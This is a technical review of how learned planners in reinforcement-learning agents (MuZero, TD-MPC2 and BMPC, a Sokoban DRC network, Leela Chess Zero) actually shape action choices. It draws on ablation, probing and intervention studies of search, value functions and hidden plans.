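The scaled scores can also make a loss look small. In Sokoban, the agent without search kept 88.1% of its score, but it solved 85% of levels instead of 97%, so it failed five times as often.

Schrittwieser and colleagues had found a similar difference between Go and video games. Their trained agent still played Atari well when it chose moves with the policy network alone. More search helped slightly, up to about 100 simulations per move. In Go, longer searches kept improving play, even when they were 100 times longer than those used in training. They suggest that the model was less accurate in Atari, and that the policy had already gained much of the benefit of search by the end of training.

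Extra search didn't help Hamrick and colleagues' agents much either. They gave the trained agents up to 625 simulations per move on every task except Go, and at 625 the median score was 4.7 points below that of the normal agent. Errors in the learned model may have accumulated, but replacing it with the real simulator raised the median by only about 2 points. In Ms. Pacman, the agent using the simulator got more than twice its usual score at 625 simulations, but the simulator gave it information it couldn't normally see, such as when the ghosts would stop being edible.

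### What happens without the prior

Hamrick and colleagues also replaced MuZero's tree search with breadth-first search, which ignores the policy prior and tries every action at one depth before going deeper, and performance collapsed. In Sokoban, which has five actions, an agent with five simulations could try each action once and pick the one with the highest estimated value, but it played far worse than the prior did alone.

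The collapse also occurred with the real simulator, so the learned dynamics didn't cause it. In that experiment, the value network was the only learned part the search relied on. Hamrick and colleagues argue that the agent rarely takes actions with a low prior, so the value network gets little training on the states they lead to, and its estimates there can be badly wrong. A breadth-first search visits all of these states and picks the highest estimate, so a single large overestimate is enough to produce a bad move. In the normal search, the prior keeps most simulations away from these states.

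This experiment changed more than the prior. The breadth-first version also kept the highest value found beyond each action, whereas MuZero averages the values, and it chose the action with the highest value, whereas MuZero chooses the one with the most visits. Taking the highest value favors overestimates. If the estimates for four equally good options are off by +0.2, −0.2, +0.1 and −0.1, the errors average to zero, but the highest estimate is 0.2 too high. So the missing prior may not account for the whole collapse.

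In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues isolated the prior more cleanly by keeping the tree search but giving every action the same prior probability. They also replaced the value network with random play inside the model, up to a fixed number of steps, so that the results would depend mainly on the learned dynamics. This unguided search partly worked in Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, but did much worse than the same search with a perfect model. It failed completely in the landing game Lunar Lander and in Breakout.

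Both teams found that MuZero's search depends heavily on the prior, but they attributed this to different networks. Hamrick and colleagues blamed the value network, which failed even with perfect dynamics. Jinke He and colleagues removed the value network and found that the learned dynamics were also unreliable. These explanations are compatible, since both networks learn mostly from situations that arise in the agent's own play.

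MuZero's search is therefore only a partial check on the policy's suggestions. It is least reliable for moves to which the prior assigns low probability. If the prior underrates a move, the model and value network may well misjudge it too.

### When search clearly beats the prior

He et al. trained 30 MuZero agents on Cart Pole, 30 on a deterministic version of Lunar Lander and 20 on Breakout, then compared each agent's normal play, with search, to moves drawn directly from its prior. Search gave substantially better results in all three environments throughout training, which seems to challenge the view that a trained MuZero hardly needs it.

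Yet the model behind this search was often inaccurate. He et al. compared the rewards it predicted for sequences of actions with the rewards those sequences actually brought. Even when the agent played as usual, the errors grew with the length of the sequence, though they were close to zero for short ones. The researchers then ranked every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole, and of four in the other two environments, by how likely the agent was to take it. The model's errors were larger for sequences the agent was less likely to take.

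In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training were also bad at evaluating the better policies that the same agents learned later. An early search could therefore have found a good plan without the model predicting that it was good. This limits how much the agent can improve in a single search, although it can still improve gradually as new experience corrects the model.

To find out where the benefit of search came from, He and colleagues restored the learned prior but kept random play in place of the value network. With enough simulations, the search still beat the prior in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, though by much less than with a perfect model. In Breakout it no longer beat the prior, so the normal agent's advantage there probably depended on the value network. Random play is a weak substitute, so the test doesn't show that the dynamics network contributed nothing.

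If the search in Breakout is useful mostly because of the value network, then the agent chooses its move based on the single number that network assigns to the end of each branch. Someone inspecting the search tree could easily miss this, because the tree also contains predicted states several moves ahead, which suggests that the agent chose its move by foreseeing them.

*Demystifying MuZero Planning* (Guei et al.) gives a more favourable account, in which planning corrects the model's errors. MuZero ranks actions by values averaged over many nodes. In Go, averaging the estimates for 15 or 30 successive states gave much smaller errors than using a single estimate, apparently because overestimates and underestimates cancelled out. Gomoku showed a similar trend. In Pong, averaging made no difference, but the errors stayed within a fixed range.

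Guei and colleagues measured these averages along games the agents had played, as a stand-in for the contents of a real search tree. A search also explores moves the agent wouldn't play, where He and colleagues found larger errors. Averaging can cancel errors only if some are too high and others too low. If the value network overrates every position that follows a certain sacrifice, the average over a thousand simulations of that sacrifice will still be too high.

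Their tests with longer searches fit this limit. More simulations improved play in Go and Gomoku, where the models were most accurate, and made no difference in Pong, where the agent already had the best possible score. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, performance fell once simulations reached the thousands.

### How the results fit together

Hamrick and colleagues also found that search helps when the agent acts. Scores fell without it in seven of their eight tasks, so their disagreement with He and colleagues is mainly about how much it helps. The difference may come from the amount of training. Hamrick and colleagues took their scores from the last tenth of training, when the prior had already learned from a very large number of searches, while He and colleagues measured the gap between acting with and without search from early on. He and colleagues suggest that search may have added little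 in the earlier study because the prior was already close to optimal. But their own gap remained at the end of training, so this can't be the whole explanation.

The choice of tasks probably matters too, but the pattern is unclear. Cart Pole resembles Acrobot, where search was crucial, yet the agents controlling Cheetah and Humanoid kept most of their scores without search. Some of the gap in both studies could also come from the consistency effect in the worked example, because both teams sampled moves from the prior's probabilities. If the prior gives the right move a probability of 95%, the agent still makes a mistake about once every 20 moves, and in a balancing task one mistake may be enough to end the attempt. Comparing the search with the prior's most likely move would remove most of this effect.

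MuZero can get good results with a poor model partly because the prior keeps the search mostly where the model is accurate. He and colleagues found that the model's predictions were accurate over short horizons and for familiar actions. The value network estimates what happens beyond that horizon, and averaging reduces some of the remaining error. This kind of search can refine what the agent already tends to do, even if it can't discover a very different plan. Consistent with this, Hamrick and colleagues found that agents that searched only two steps ahead during training still learned reasonably strong priors, even in Sokoban and Go.

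An inspector could record how often an agent's most visited action differs from the action its prior rates most probable. If the two always match, the search isn't changing which move the agent prefers, however large the tree. If they differ in 3% of positions, those are the positions where the inspector can use the tree to explain something that the prior doesn't.

### Newer tests

Nobody appears to have repeated Hamrick and colleagues' comparison of five versions on a current agent, so the 90.3% figure describes MuZero as it was in 2020, on eight tasks. Several studies from 2026 address parts of the question, but they use other kinds of planner.

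In *Finding the Time to Think* (Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues, 2026), AlphaZero-style agents with a perfect simulator played Pac-Man, Tetris and the board game Hex better when they ran more simulations. This supports the idea that search helps more when the model is accurate, although Hamrick and colleagues found that a perfect simulator helped little in most of their tasks.

The games in this study keep running while the agent plans. In Pac-Man, Tetris and Snake, a small additional network selects whether each search lasts one, two, three or four frames. During the search, the planner's own policy network controls the game, taking about two milliseconds per move. On the longest setting, three moves out of four therefore come directly from the policy network. The search simulates these moves before planning the one that follows, but it doesn't choose them. Varying the search length in this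 way beat every fixed length, as one would expect if some situations need planning more than others.

*Learning-Guided Planning in Large Dynamic Action Spaces* (2026) describes a planner for a mobile charger that serves a network of sensors. When the charger skipped the search and went to the stop that its policy rated highest, performance fell by only 0.0140 in ten paired scenarios. The search had a measurable benefit, but the policy had already done most of the selection by narrowing about 1,125 possible stops at each decision to the 32 that the search could consider. MuZero's search may eventually try an action with a low prior if it runs long enough, but this planner's search can't consider a stop outside the 32 at that decision, so its tree contains no estimate of what the charger would have gained by going there.

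Planners without a policy prior raise a related problem. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) examines agents that generate many action sequences, score each one with a world model and carry out the best. After a wide search, the top-scoring sequence succeeded about as often as others the search had arrived at, so explaining why it scored slightly higher would reveal little about why the agent succeeded. Success depended more on how widely the agents searched and how often they replanned. In Push-T, a block-pushing task, one large search succeeded 67.4% of the time, compared with 36.1% for repeated small ones. In a maze, repeated small searches did better, with 89.6% against 77.1%, although they scored only about a fifth as many sequences.

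## TD-MPC2 and its successors: how a value function shapes short plans

MuZero's search gives each possible move its own branch. That doesn't work directly for a robot, which can apply any force within a continuous range at each joint. TD-MPC2, a 2023 agent that controls simulated robots, instead samples hundreds of short action sequences and looks only three steps ahead. A value function estimates the reward after those steps, and a policy network proposes some of the sequences. This allows two kinds of bypass. The policy network can act without the planner, as in MuZero, and the value function can determine which plan is chosen based on factors that don't appear in any of the three planned steps.

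### Planning three steps at a time

In model predictive control (MPC), a controller uses a model to plan a short way ahead, carries out only the first action, observes the result and plans again. Engineers have used MPC since the 1970s. TD-MPC2 learns its model from experience. Like MuZero's model, the model predicts rewards and hidden states, not images.

At each time step, the planner considers 512 sequences of three actions. The policy network proposes 24 of them by acting inside the world model. The planner draws the rest at random from a bell curve for each action, centred at first on what remains of the previous plan. It scores all the sequences, keeps the best 64 and shifts the bell curves towards them, giving more weight to those with higher scores. After six rounds, or eight for robots with many joints, the agent takes its first action from the final curve. Spieler and Behnke (2026)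 report in *Dream-MPC* that each decision requires 9,216 evaluations of the world model.

TD-MPC2's policy influences the search less than MuZero's prior does, because most of the candidate action sequences don't come from the policy. So the planner can find actions that the policy would never propose.

The score of a sequence is

score = r0 + γ·r1 + γ²·r2 + γ³·Q(z3, a3)

where r0, r1 and r2 are the predicted rewards, z3 is the predicted state after three actions, and a3 is the action the policy network would take there. Q estimates the total reward if the policy network took over from that point. It never does take over, since the agent plans again after one step, but every plan gets its score on that assumption.

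### How much the value function decides

Suppose the agent earns a reward of 1 at every step forever, and the discount γ is 0.99. The discounted total is then 100. The three planned steps contribute 1 + 0.99 + 0.9801 = 2.97, and the value function contributes the remaining 97.03. This split depends on the discount, which *EfficientTDMPC* (Evers, Meo and colleagues, 2026) lists as ranging from 0.95 to 0.995 for two agents descended from TD-MPC2. The planned steps would contribute 14% of the total at 0.95 and 1.5% at 0.995.

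It would be a mistake to conclude that the value function makes 97% of the decision. The planner compares candidates, so anything that is the same for all of them cancels out. Here are two pairs of candidates, again with a discount of 0.99:

| Candidate | Planned rewards | Discounted sum | Value of last state | Discounted value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pair, A | 1, 1, 1 | 2.97 | 100 | 97.03 | 100.00 |
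| First pair, B | 0, 1, 1 | 1.97 | 100 | 97.03 | 99.00 |
| Second pair, A | 1, 1, 1 | 2.97 | 95 | 92.18 | 95.15 |
| Second pair, B | 0, 1, 1 | 1.97 | 100 | 97.03 | 99.00 |

The value function supplies about 97% of the score in both pairs, but it decides only the second. In the first pair, A wins entirely because its planned steps earn 1 more in reward. In the second, A has the same lead in planned reward, but B's last state is worth 4.85 more after discounting, so B wins.

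If the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, two plans can differ by at most 2.97 in planned reward, so a gap of more than 3.06 between the values of their last states determines which plan scores higher. That gap is small on a scale from 0 to 100, so a modest error in the value function can reverse a decision. This probably matters most when an action's consequences arrive late. The planned rewards may reflect a robot's fall if it happens within three steps, but if the robot is starting to lean and will fall in ten, only the value function can account for the fall.

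Even when the value function determines which plan the agent chooses, the agent uses the world model to predict the state that the value function evaluates. The agent hasn't ignored its plan, but someone who read only the predicted rewards in the second pair would think it had rejected the better one. Recording how much each part of the score varies across the 512 candidates would show which decisions the value function determines.

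### What happens without the planner

In *Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) compared TD-MPC2's planner with its policy network on three running tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated control problems. In Walker Run, which has a simple two-legged body, the network did about as well as the planner. In Humanoid Run and Dog Run, the network struggled to improve while the planner scored well. By the world model's own estimates, the planner's final action sequence beat the policy's proposals by a growing margin in these two harder tasks as training went on, while in Walker Run there was little left to improve.

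Their own agent, BMPC, trains the policy network to imitate the planner. Spieler and Behnke later ran trained versions of both agents with the planner and with the policy network alone. The first five tasks below have a maximum score of 1,000. The last three come from HumanoidBench, where each action sets 61 values to control a humanoid robot with two dexterous hands.

| Task | TD-MPC2, planner | TD-MPC2, policy only | BMPC, planner | BMPC, policy only |
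|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog Run | 358 | 89 | 678 | 670 |
| Humanoid Run | 344 | 65 | 528 | 458 |
| Dog Walk | 933 | 298 | 937 | 930 |
| Humanoid Walk | 899 | 142 | 917 | 930 |
| Acrobot Swingup | 595 | 551 | 587 | 564 |
| HumanoidBench Slide | 237 | 14 | 442 | 250 |
| HumanoidBench Stair | 100 | 24 | 403 | 208 |
| HumanoidBench Maze | 169 | 111 | 349 | 121 |

In these removal tests, TD-MPC2 lost 75% of its score in Dog Run and 81% in Humanoid Run without its planner, while BMPC lost 1% and 13%. Each figure averages three training runs, and TD-MPC2's Dog Run scores varied so much between runs that 358 is only a rough estimate. The gap in Dog Walk is much more reliable. Even where TD-MPC2's score fell sharply, its policy might still agree with the planner on most individual actions, because one bad movement can make a running robot fall.

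BMPC trains its policy network to imitate its planner. Wang and colleagues describe the policy as nearly on par with the planner, which is true on the Control Suite, where the policy averaged 706 over eight tasks and the planner 711. It is much less true on HumanoidBench, where BMPC without the planner kept only about half its score in Stair and about a third in Maze.

Acrobot was the task where MuZero depended most on its search, but on a version of it, TD-MPC2's policy kept 93% of the agent's score without planning. The setups differ in several ways, but the task alone evidently doesn't determine whether an agent needs to plan when it acts.

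The planner can also make the agent perform worse. On eight robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, BMPC succeeded 83% of the time with the policy alone and 58% with the planner. With three training runs per task, chance could account for much of the difference. But Evers and colleagues warn that this kind of planner can exploit errors in its model or value function, as breadth-first search probably did in MuZero.

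### The same parts with different training

BMPC keeps TD-MPC2's world model and planning method but replaces its five networks that estimate the value of an action with two that estimate the value of a state. The two methods differ mainly in how they train the policy network. TD-MPC2 trains it to choose actions with high estimated values, and nothing keeps it close to the planner. BMPC trains it to reproduce the planner's distribution of actions.

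One formula covers both methods. Serra-Gomez, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2025), in *A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors*, train the policy to maximise

expected Q − λ · KL(policy ‖ planner)

where KL measures how much the policy's distribution of actions differs from the planner's. Setting the weight λ to 0 gives TD-MPC2's way of training the policy, and letting it grow without limit gives BMPC's. A person looking at a diagram of the agent couldn't tell which value its designers had used. The same architecture can therefore have a weak bypass, with a policy that fails without the planner, or a strong one, with a policy that can replace it.

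Intermediate weights often worked best. With the planner running, the combined HumanoidBench score was 255 for TD-MPC2 and 590 for BMPC, compared with 723 for λ = 1 and 744 for λ = 9. Serra-Gomez and colleagues suspect that pure imitation makes the policy settle too early on one way of acting. Designers therefore have a reason to train the policy to stay close to the planner even if they never intend to switch the planner off. As a side effect, the policy may learn to act well without the planner.

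Wang and colleagues trained an additional policy to imitate the planner in Dog Run and Humanoid Run, and found that it improved the full agent only when the value function learned from it. Performance didn't improve when they used the new policy only to propose action sequences and the value function continued to learn from the old one. The policy therefore has more influence than its share of the candidates (24 of 512) suggests, because it affects the action mostly through the value at the end of every candidate.

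Spieler and Behnke's narrower planner takes only five action sequences from the policy and makes one small adjustment to each, so it needs 15 evaluations of the world model instead of 9,216. In Dog Walk, it scored 389 with TD-MPC2's trained networks, compared with 298 for the policy alone and 933 for the original planner. With BMPC's networks it scored 946, slightly better than the original planner. The new planner also penalises uncertain values, but adding a similar penalty to TD-MPC2's original planner hardly changed its score in this task. TD-MPC2 seems to walk well because its planner finds good actions that are quite different from any its policy proposes, whereas BMPC's policy already proposes good ones.

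### How planner, policy and value estimates come apart

The planner chooses the actions that generate TD-MPC2's training data, but the value function estimates the return from following the policy network. It therefore has to evaluate actions the agent seldom takes. *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (2020) described this problem in an earlier agent, called it "actor divergence", and addressed it by keeping the planner close to the policy.

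Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TD-M(PC)²*, measured the resulting errors by comparing TD-MPC2's value estimates with the rewards that the policy network collected over 100 episodes. The estimates were too high by 15% in Hopper Stand, a simple task, and by 231% in Dog Trot. On HumanoidBench they were too high by 746% in Slide and 2,159% in Run. The largest percentages are probably due in part to how little the policy achieves by itself. In Spieler and Behnke's tests, it scored only 8 in Run, so even a moderate error would be a large multiple of the true value.

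Lin and colleagues use a small example to explain why more experience doesn't correct these errors. Successful planning can keep an agent from visiting the states whose values it has wrong. In a world with six states, two of which end the episode, an agent overestimates the value of one end state. When it starts on the left, looking one step ahead is enough for it to find the other end state, worth 10, so it never discovers its mistake. When it starts on the right, the same mistake leads it to the wrong end state. An agent that followed its value estimates without planning would have visited the overrated state at once and corrected the error.

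They also derive an upper limit on how far the planner can outperform the policy, and conclude from it that we should expect a large gap. An upper limit can't establish that, and this one rules out almost nothing. With a horizon of 3 and a discount of 0.99, it allows the gap to grow about 66-fold in each round of training. The measured errors and the small example are better evidence.

If the value estimates are so wrong, it is surprising that TD-MPC2 works as well as it does. Lin and colleagues point out that looking H steps ahead reduces the agent's dependence on accurate values by at least a factor of γ^(H−1). For three steps and a discount of 0.99, this factor is 0.98, so the guaranteed improvement is only 2%. Cancellation may explain more, because the planner compares plans, and overrating every state by 50 points wouldn't change its choices.

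Multiplying every value by the same factor can change which plan the planner picks. Suppose plan A leads by 1 in planned reward, and plan B ends in a state worth 0.5 more. The planner correctly picks A. If the value function triples all its estimates, B's lead in final-state value becomes 1.5, or 1.46 after discounting, and the planner picks B. This kind of overestimation gives the value function too much influence over the choice relative to the planned rewards.

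Later measurements complicate the account of systematic overestimation. Spieler and Behnke found a smaller error in Dog Run, which changed from overestimation to underestimation by the end of training. They also trained a version of TD-MPC2 without its planner. Its value function made small errors when estimating the value of its own poor policy, but it predicted practically the same low value for every episode played by BMPC's much better policy. Such a value function would be little help in choosing between good plans, however accurate it was about the agent's usual behaviour.

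Lin and colleagues propose a fix that takes fewer than ten lines of code. They add a term to the policy's training that rewards it for choosing actions the planner would probably have chosen. They leave the planner unrestricted because they expect restrictions to reduce exploration. The value estimates became much more accurate, and by the end of training the average HumanoidBench score was more than twice TD-MPC2's. On the two tasks where they tried it, a policy trained only to copy the planner did nearly as well as one also trained to maximise Q.

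Copying stored plans is difficult because they go out of date as the agent improves. BMPC therefore regularly plans again for a small sample of past situations. Evers and colleagues note that the agent never carries out these new plans, so it collects no data that could expose errors in them. The policy can then learn those errors from the planner. Their agent lowers a new plan's score when its value estimates disagree. This penalty helped in tasks where failure ends the episode early, but not in the others.

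### Changing how the value function enters the score

Evers and colleagues also changed how the planner scores action sequences when the agent acts. They doubled the horizon to six steps and averaged six scores for each sequence. The first score adds one planned reward to the value of the state reached, the second adds two planned rewards to the value of the next state, and so on. To score well, a plan now has to pass through high-value states all along the way, so one overrated state at the end isn't enough. If the last state's value is 12 points too high, an ordinary six-step score with a discount of 0.99 rises by 11.3, but the average rises by only 1.9.

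Averaging makes the score depend slightly less on planned rewards and slightly more on the value function, but less on any single estimate. In the earlier example with a reward of 1 at every step, planned rewards supply 5.9% of an ordinary six-step score and 3.4% of the average. With this and several other changes, the agent reached BMPC's final performance with 57% fewer steps of experience.

Boyalakuntla, Liu and Boularias (2026), in *Beyond Policy Alignment*, treat the planner, policy and value function as a loop in which an error in one affects the data the others learn from. They make three changes to Lin and colleagues' agent, one of which lowers the value of a plan's last state when the agent's value networks disagree about it. Together, the changes raised the average score from 199 to 466 in HumanoidBench's Hurdle task and from 98 to 387 in Balance Hard, though results varied widely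 between runs and the new agent did worse on five of the 13 tasks. Without the disagreement penalty, the scores were 296 and 206. Because the penalty also changed the experience the agent collected during training, these scores don't isolate its effect on the choice of action.

Spieler and Behnke's experiments come closer to isolating it, because they added a penalty to already trained agents, which changed how plans were scored but left the world model, policy and value networks the same. In Balance Simple, BMPC's score rose from 489 to 778. In Reach, where the robot has to touch a point with its left hand, TD-MPC2's score fell from 5,037 to 399. The penalty depends on the average value multiplied by the disagreement, so it grows quickly in tasks with large rewards such as Reach, where it may have outweighed everything else in the scoring. In Dog Run, TD-MPC2 scored 376 with the penalty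 and 358 without it.

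## Sokoban and chess networks: plans held outside any module named planner

The agents described so far all have a part designed for looking ahead. A network without such a part can also plan if it learns to keep a plan in its hidden state. The best-studied example plays Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle used in the Imagination-Augmented Agent experiments. Guez and colleagues introduced this network, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), in 2019 and trained it with ordinary model-free reinforcement learning. Its architecture diagram shows no planner or world model, so someone relying on the diagram would probably conclude that the network acts by reflex.

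The DRC turns the board into a grid of numbers with the same layout. Three recurrent layers process this grid in three passes, called ticks, before each move. Each layer stores 32 numbers for every square and carries them from tick to tick and from move to move. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, report that the solve rate rises by 4.7% when the network gets extra ticks by receiving the opening position ten times before it has to move. The repeated image contains no new information, so the gain must come from the extra computation. This is consistent with planning, but a network that only refines rules of thumb might also benefit.

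### What the probes read on each square

Bush and colleagues looked inside the DRC to find out. They guessed that a planning network would store two facts about every square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, and the direction in which it will next push a box off it. Each fact has five possible values: up, down, left, right or never.

To look for these facts, they trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers. For each possible answer k, a probe multiplies the activations g by a list of learned weights w_k to get a score, w_k·g, and then picks the answer with the highest score. The probe for a square received only the 32 numbers that one layer stores for that square. With 160 weights, it is far too small to solve a Sokoban level by itself.

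The probes predicted the agent's later behaviour much better than similar probes that received the board instead of the hidden state. Probes that also received the neighbouring squares did hardly any better, so the network evidently stores the information about a square at that square. When Bush and colleagues drew the predictions for a whole board as arrows, the arrows mostly joined up into paths from boxes to targets. Some of these plans had gaps, such as a missing arrow in the middle of a route.

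The arrows change from tick to tick. Routes grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, often several at once. In some levels the network first draws an obvious route that turns out to be blocked, then replaces it with a longer one or assigns the box to another target. Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for the first five steps in each of 1,000 levels, which gave it 15 extra ticks, and the decoded plans became more accurate over those ticks. During training, the agent began to benefit from such pauses at about the time the probes could first decode its plans reliably.

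### Writing in a different route

A hidden state can predict an action without influencing it, so Bush and colleagues also changed the plan. They built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's weights for "never" to the hidden state at squares along the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. They counted the intervention as a success if the agent solved the level by the long route. One set of levels tested the agent's own path, and the other tested the path of a box. Each set had 200 levels, made from 25 designs in eight orientations.

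| Layer changed | Agent's path, probe weights | Agent's path, random weights | Box's path, probe weights | Box's path, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Results varied widely between sets of random weights, but the probe weights did much better in every layer. This is close to a replacement test, but the experimenters only closed one route and marked the start of another. The network filled in the rest of the new plan, which is better evidence of planning than if the intervention had dictated every move. In the examples they show, the decoded plan changed to the long route before the agent had finished walking it.

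The experiment doesn't show how much of the agent's ordinary behaviour depends on the plan. The experimenters repeated the "never" marks at every step, which may have made them strong enough to work like walls. An agent could obey such marks and still choose many of its ordinary moves by simpler rules.

### How the network builds a route

Taufeeque and colleagues found a simpler description of the plan. Each of the three layers stores 32 numbers, called channels, for every square, which makes 96 channels in total. Taufeeque and colleagues call 59 of these path channels. In a path channel, a high value on a square means that the agent or a box will move from there in a particular direction. Researchers can read the plan from these channels without training a probe.

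The network builds the plan through its learned weights. Suppose a box has to move four squares to the right. The network first activates the "push right" channels next to the box and next to the target. At later ticks, certain weights extend this activity square by square, forward from the box and backward from the target, until the two segments meet. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which the same weights pass back along the route, erasing it so that another route can replace it. If two directions are active on one square, the stronger suppresses the weaker.

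These weights encode where a move leads, so the network has learned part of a world model that nobody labelled as one. The network usually chooses the shorter route because that route's two ends meet sooner. The activity in the path channels doesn't reflect the length of a route, even though the training reward subtracts 0.1 for every step. Taufeeque and colleagues used this timing to make the agent choose the longer of two paths. They also got a network trained on 10×10 boards to solve a 40×40 level by making the route-extending weights 1.4 times as strong. They found the same kinds of channels and weights in four other separately trained networks.

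Changing the path channels for boxes and the agent made the agent take a different action in 88.1% of attempts. Using probes like those of Bush and colleagues changed the action in 82.5% of attempts for box movements but only 20.7% for the agent's own movements. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes also rely on channels that correlate with the plan but don't control the move.

### Leela looks ahead before its search begins

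The chess engine Leela Chess Zero has a labelled planner, a tree search like AlphaZero's that is guided by a policy network. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) switched off the search to test whether the policy network looks ahead by itself. The network picks each move in a single pass, yet it reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

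This network is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It has 15 layers and a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares. Its attention heads copy information from one square to another. Jenner and colleagues tested the network on about 22,500 puzzles that it solves and a weaker network doesn't. In one of them, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a pawn captures it, and a rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network uses the later checkmate to choose its first move, its activations on h4 should affect whether it plays the knight to g6.

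The researchers replaced the activations on one square at a time with activations from a slightly altered board. In layer 10, doing this to the square of the player's second move (h4 in the example) reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, equivalent to a fall from 50% to 13%. For most other squares, the largest effect in each puzzle averaged 0.55. One attention head in layer 12 often copies information from the second move's square to the first move's square. Setting that single connection to zero, out of about 1.5 million, reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe also identified the second move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random weights.

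*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found traces of moves up to the seventh, counting both players' moves, though the traces were faint by then. The network also seems to consider more than one line of play. When Cruz disrupted the squares that mattered for one winning line, it often switched to the other. How far it looked ahead depended strongly on the type of position. Both studies used puzzles chosen for their difficulty, so their results don't show how often Leela looks ahead in an ordinary game.

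An agent that plays without its search may therefore still be planning. When Hamrick and colleagues tested MuZero without its search, the results couldn't show whether the policy network was doing some of the lookahead itself. Similarly, Leela's search tree displays the prior for a move as a single probability, which doesn't reveal whether it came from looking ahead to a checkmate or only from matching a familiar pattern.

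### How residual connections carry a plan and let later layers override it

Leela's policy network can keep a future move in store because its residual connections add up what every layer contributes. If x₀ is the input for a square and hᵢ is what layer i adds, the activations after n layers are

xₙ = x₀ + h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ

Leela also rescales the sum after each addition, so the exact formula is more complicated. Because of this sum, a result that layer 10 adds on h4 can still be there when the attention head in layer 12 copies it to g6. Similarly, each new hidden state in the DRC includes a share of the old one, so a route can survive from one move to the next.

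Because the layers add to a common sum, a later layer can also outweigh an earlier one. Suppose a sacrifice has a score of 3 after 14 layers and a quiet move has a score of 2. If the last layer subtracts 1 from the sacrifice's score and adds 1 to the quiet move's, the network plays the quiet move, even though the sacrifice scored higher after the earlier layers.

Something like this happens in Leela. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*) fed each layer's activations into the network's output stage to see which move it would have played at that point. They collected 8,648 difficult puzzles in which an intermediate layer found the solution but the full network played a different move. Nearly half of these puzzles ended in checkmate. In 63.4% of them, the right move still ranked first just before the last processing step of the last layer.

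The look-ahead still worked on these puzzles, since Jenner and colleagues' tests gave similar results, with somewhat weaker effects. But 87.3% of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and the later layers increasingly favoured safe play. When Sandmann and colleagues shifted the activations so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles. In a more general set, the same change let it solve about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. Part of the effect may therefore come from bolder play in general, which suits puzzles full of sacrifices, rather than from restoring the answer that the look-ahead had found.

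This is a bypass within a single network. The plan is present and raises the probability of the right move, but a habit of safe play determines the network's choice. Leela's tree search can often correct the mistake. In a re-run of the search used for training, an average of 93.1% of visits went to the correct move. But in normal play, the engine needs more search to find that move than it would if its prior came from the second-to-last layer. This is to be expected, since a low prior also delayed the better move in the MuZero example.

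### When an agent has both a planner and a memory

Thinker, the 2023 agent that learns which actions to try in its world model, could also act without using its simulations. At each simulated step, it chooses an action and decides whether to return to the current position, then receives a compact summary of the results, including predicted rewards, estimated values and how often it has tried each action. But its designers can also give it the actual board, and it could choose its moves directly from that.

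No fixed rule converts the simulations into a move. Chung and colleagues point out that the agent could learn a standard method such as tree search, or learn to ignore the model if planning doesn't help. They also see it as an advantage that people can view the agent's plan before it acts. In one of their Sokoban examples, the agent simulates four routes and then follows the third for five moves.

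Plans of this kind are useful for prediction. In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) trained networks to forecast an agent's next five moves in Sokoban. For MuZero, the share of completely correct forecasts rose from 40% to 87% when the forecaster was given the most visited path in the search. Thinker's simulations gave a similar improvement, while the DRC's hidden state gave only a moderate one. So agents with explicit planners tend to follow the plans they display, at least in this game. The DRC's hidden state also didn't help to forecast whether the agent would step on a blue square that had no effect on its reward, perhaps because the network didn't represent the colour. The hidden state may therefore be no help to an inspector who wants to predict behaviour that doesn't affect the reward.

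Good forecasts don't prove that the displayed plan controls the move, because the agent could be following an earlier plan held in memory and producing simulations that match it. Chung and colleagues note that a Thinker agent with memory, such as a recurrent network, could learn a wider range of planning methods because it could keep the results of earlier simulations. The DRC, a recurrent network, can store a whole route.

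Suppose such an agent finds a good five-move route before its first move and stores it. Before the second move, an experimenter alters the new simulations to favour a different route, but the agent keeps following the first. It would be acting on the simulations it ran a move earlier, though the experimenter might conclude that it ignores its simulations altogether. The design makes this possible, but nobody appears to have tested whether it happens in Thinker.

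### Resetting or swapping the hidden state

Changing the displayed plan and the hidden state separately shows how each affects the agent's action. For example, an imaginary agent can go left or right. P is the plan it displays and H is the plan stored in its hidden state, each equal to +1 for left and −1 for right. The agent goes left if 0.3P + 0.7H is positive.

| Displayed plan | Stored plan | Score | Action |
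|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | −1.0 | Right |
| Left | Right | −0.4 | Right |
| Right | Left | 0.4 | Left |
| Left | Left | 1.0 | Left |

Changing the stored plan reverses this agent's next move, but changing only the displayed plan has no effect on that move. If the agent copies the displayed plan into its memory after each move, a lasting edit to the display takes effect one move late. An experimenter who edits the display for a single move and checks only that move would miss the effect.

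To swap hidden states in a real agent, the experimenter needs two histories that end on the same board but leave the agent planning different routes. A Sokoban level with two equally good solutions could provide them. The boards should match because the hidden state also contains other information, such as where the boxes are, and a hidden state from another level could disrupt the agent's behavior for reasons unrelated to its plan.

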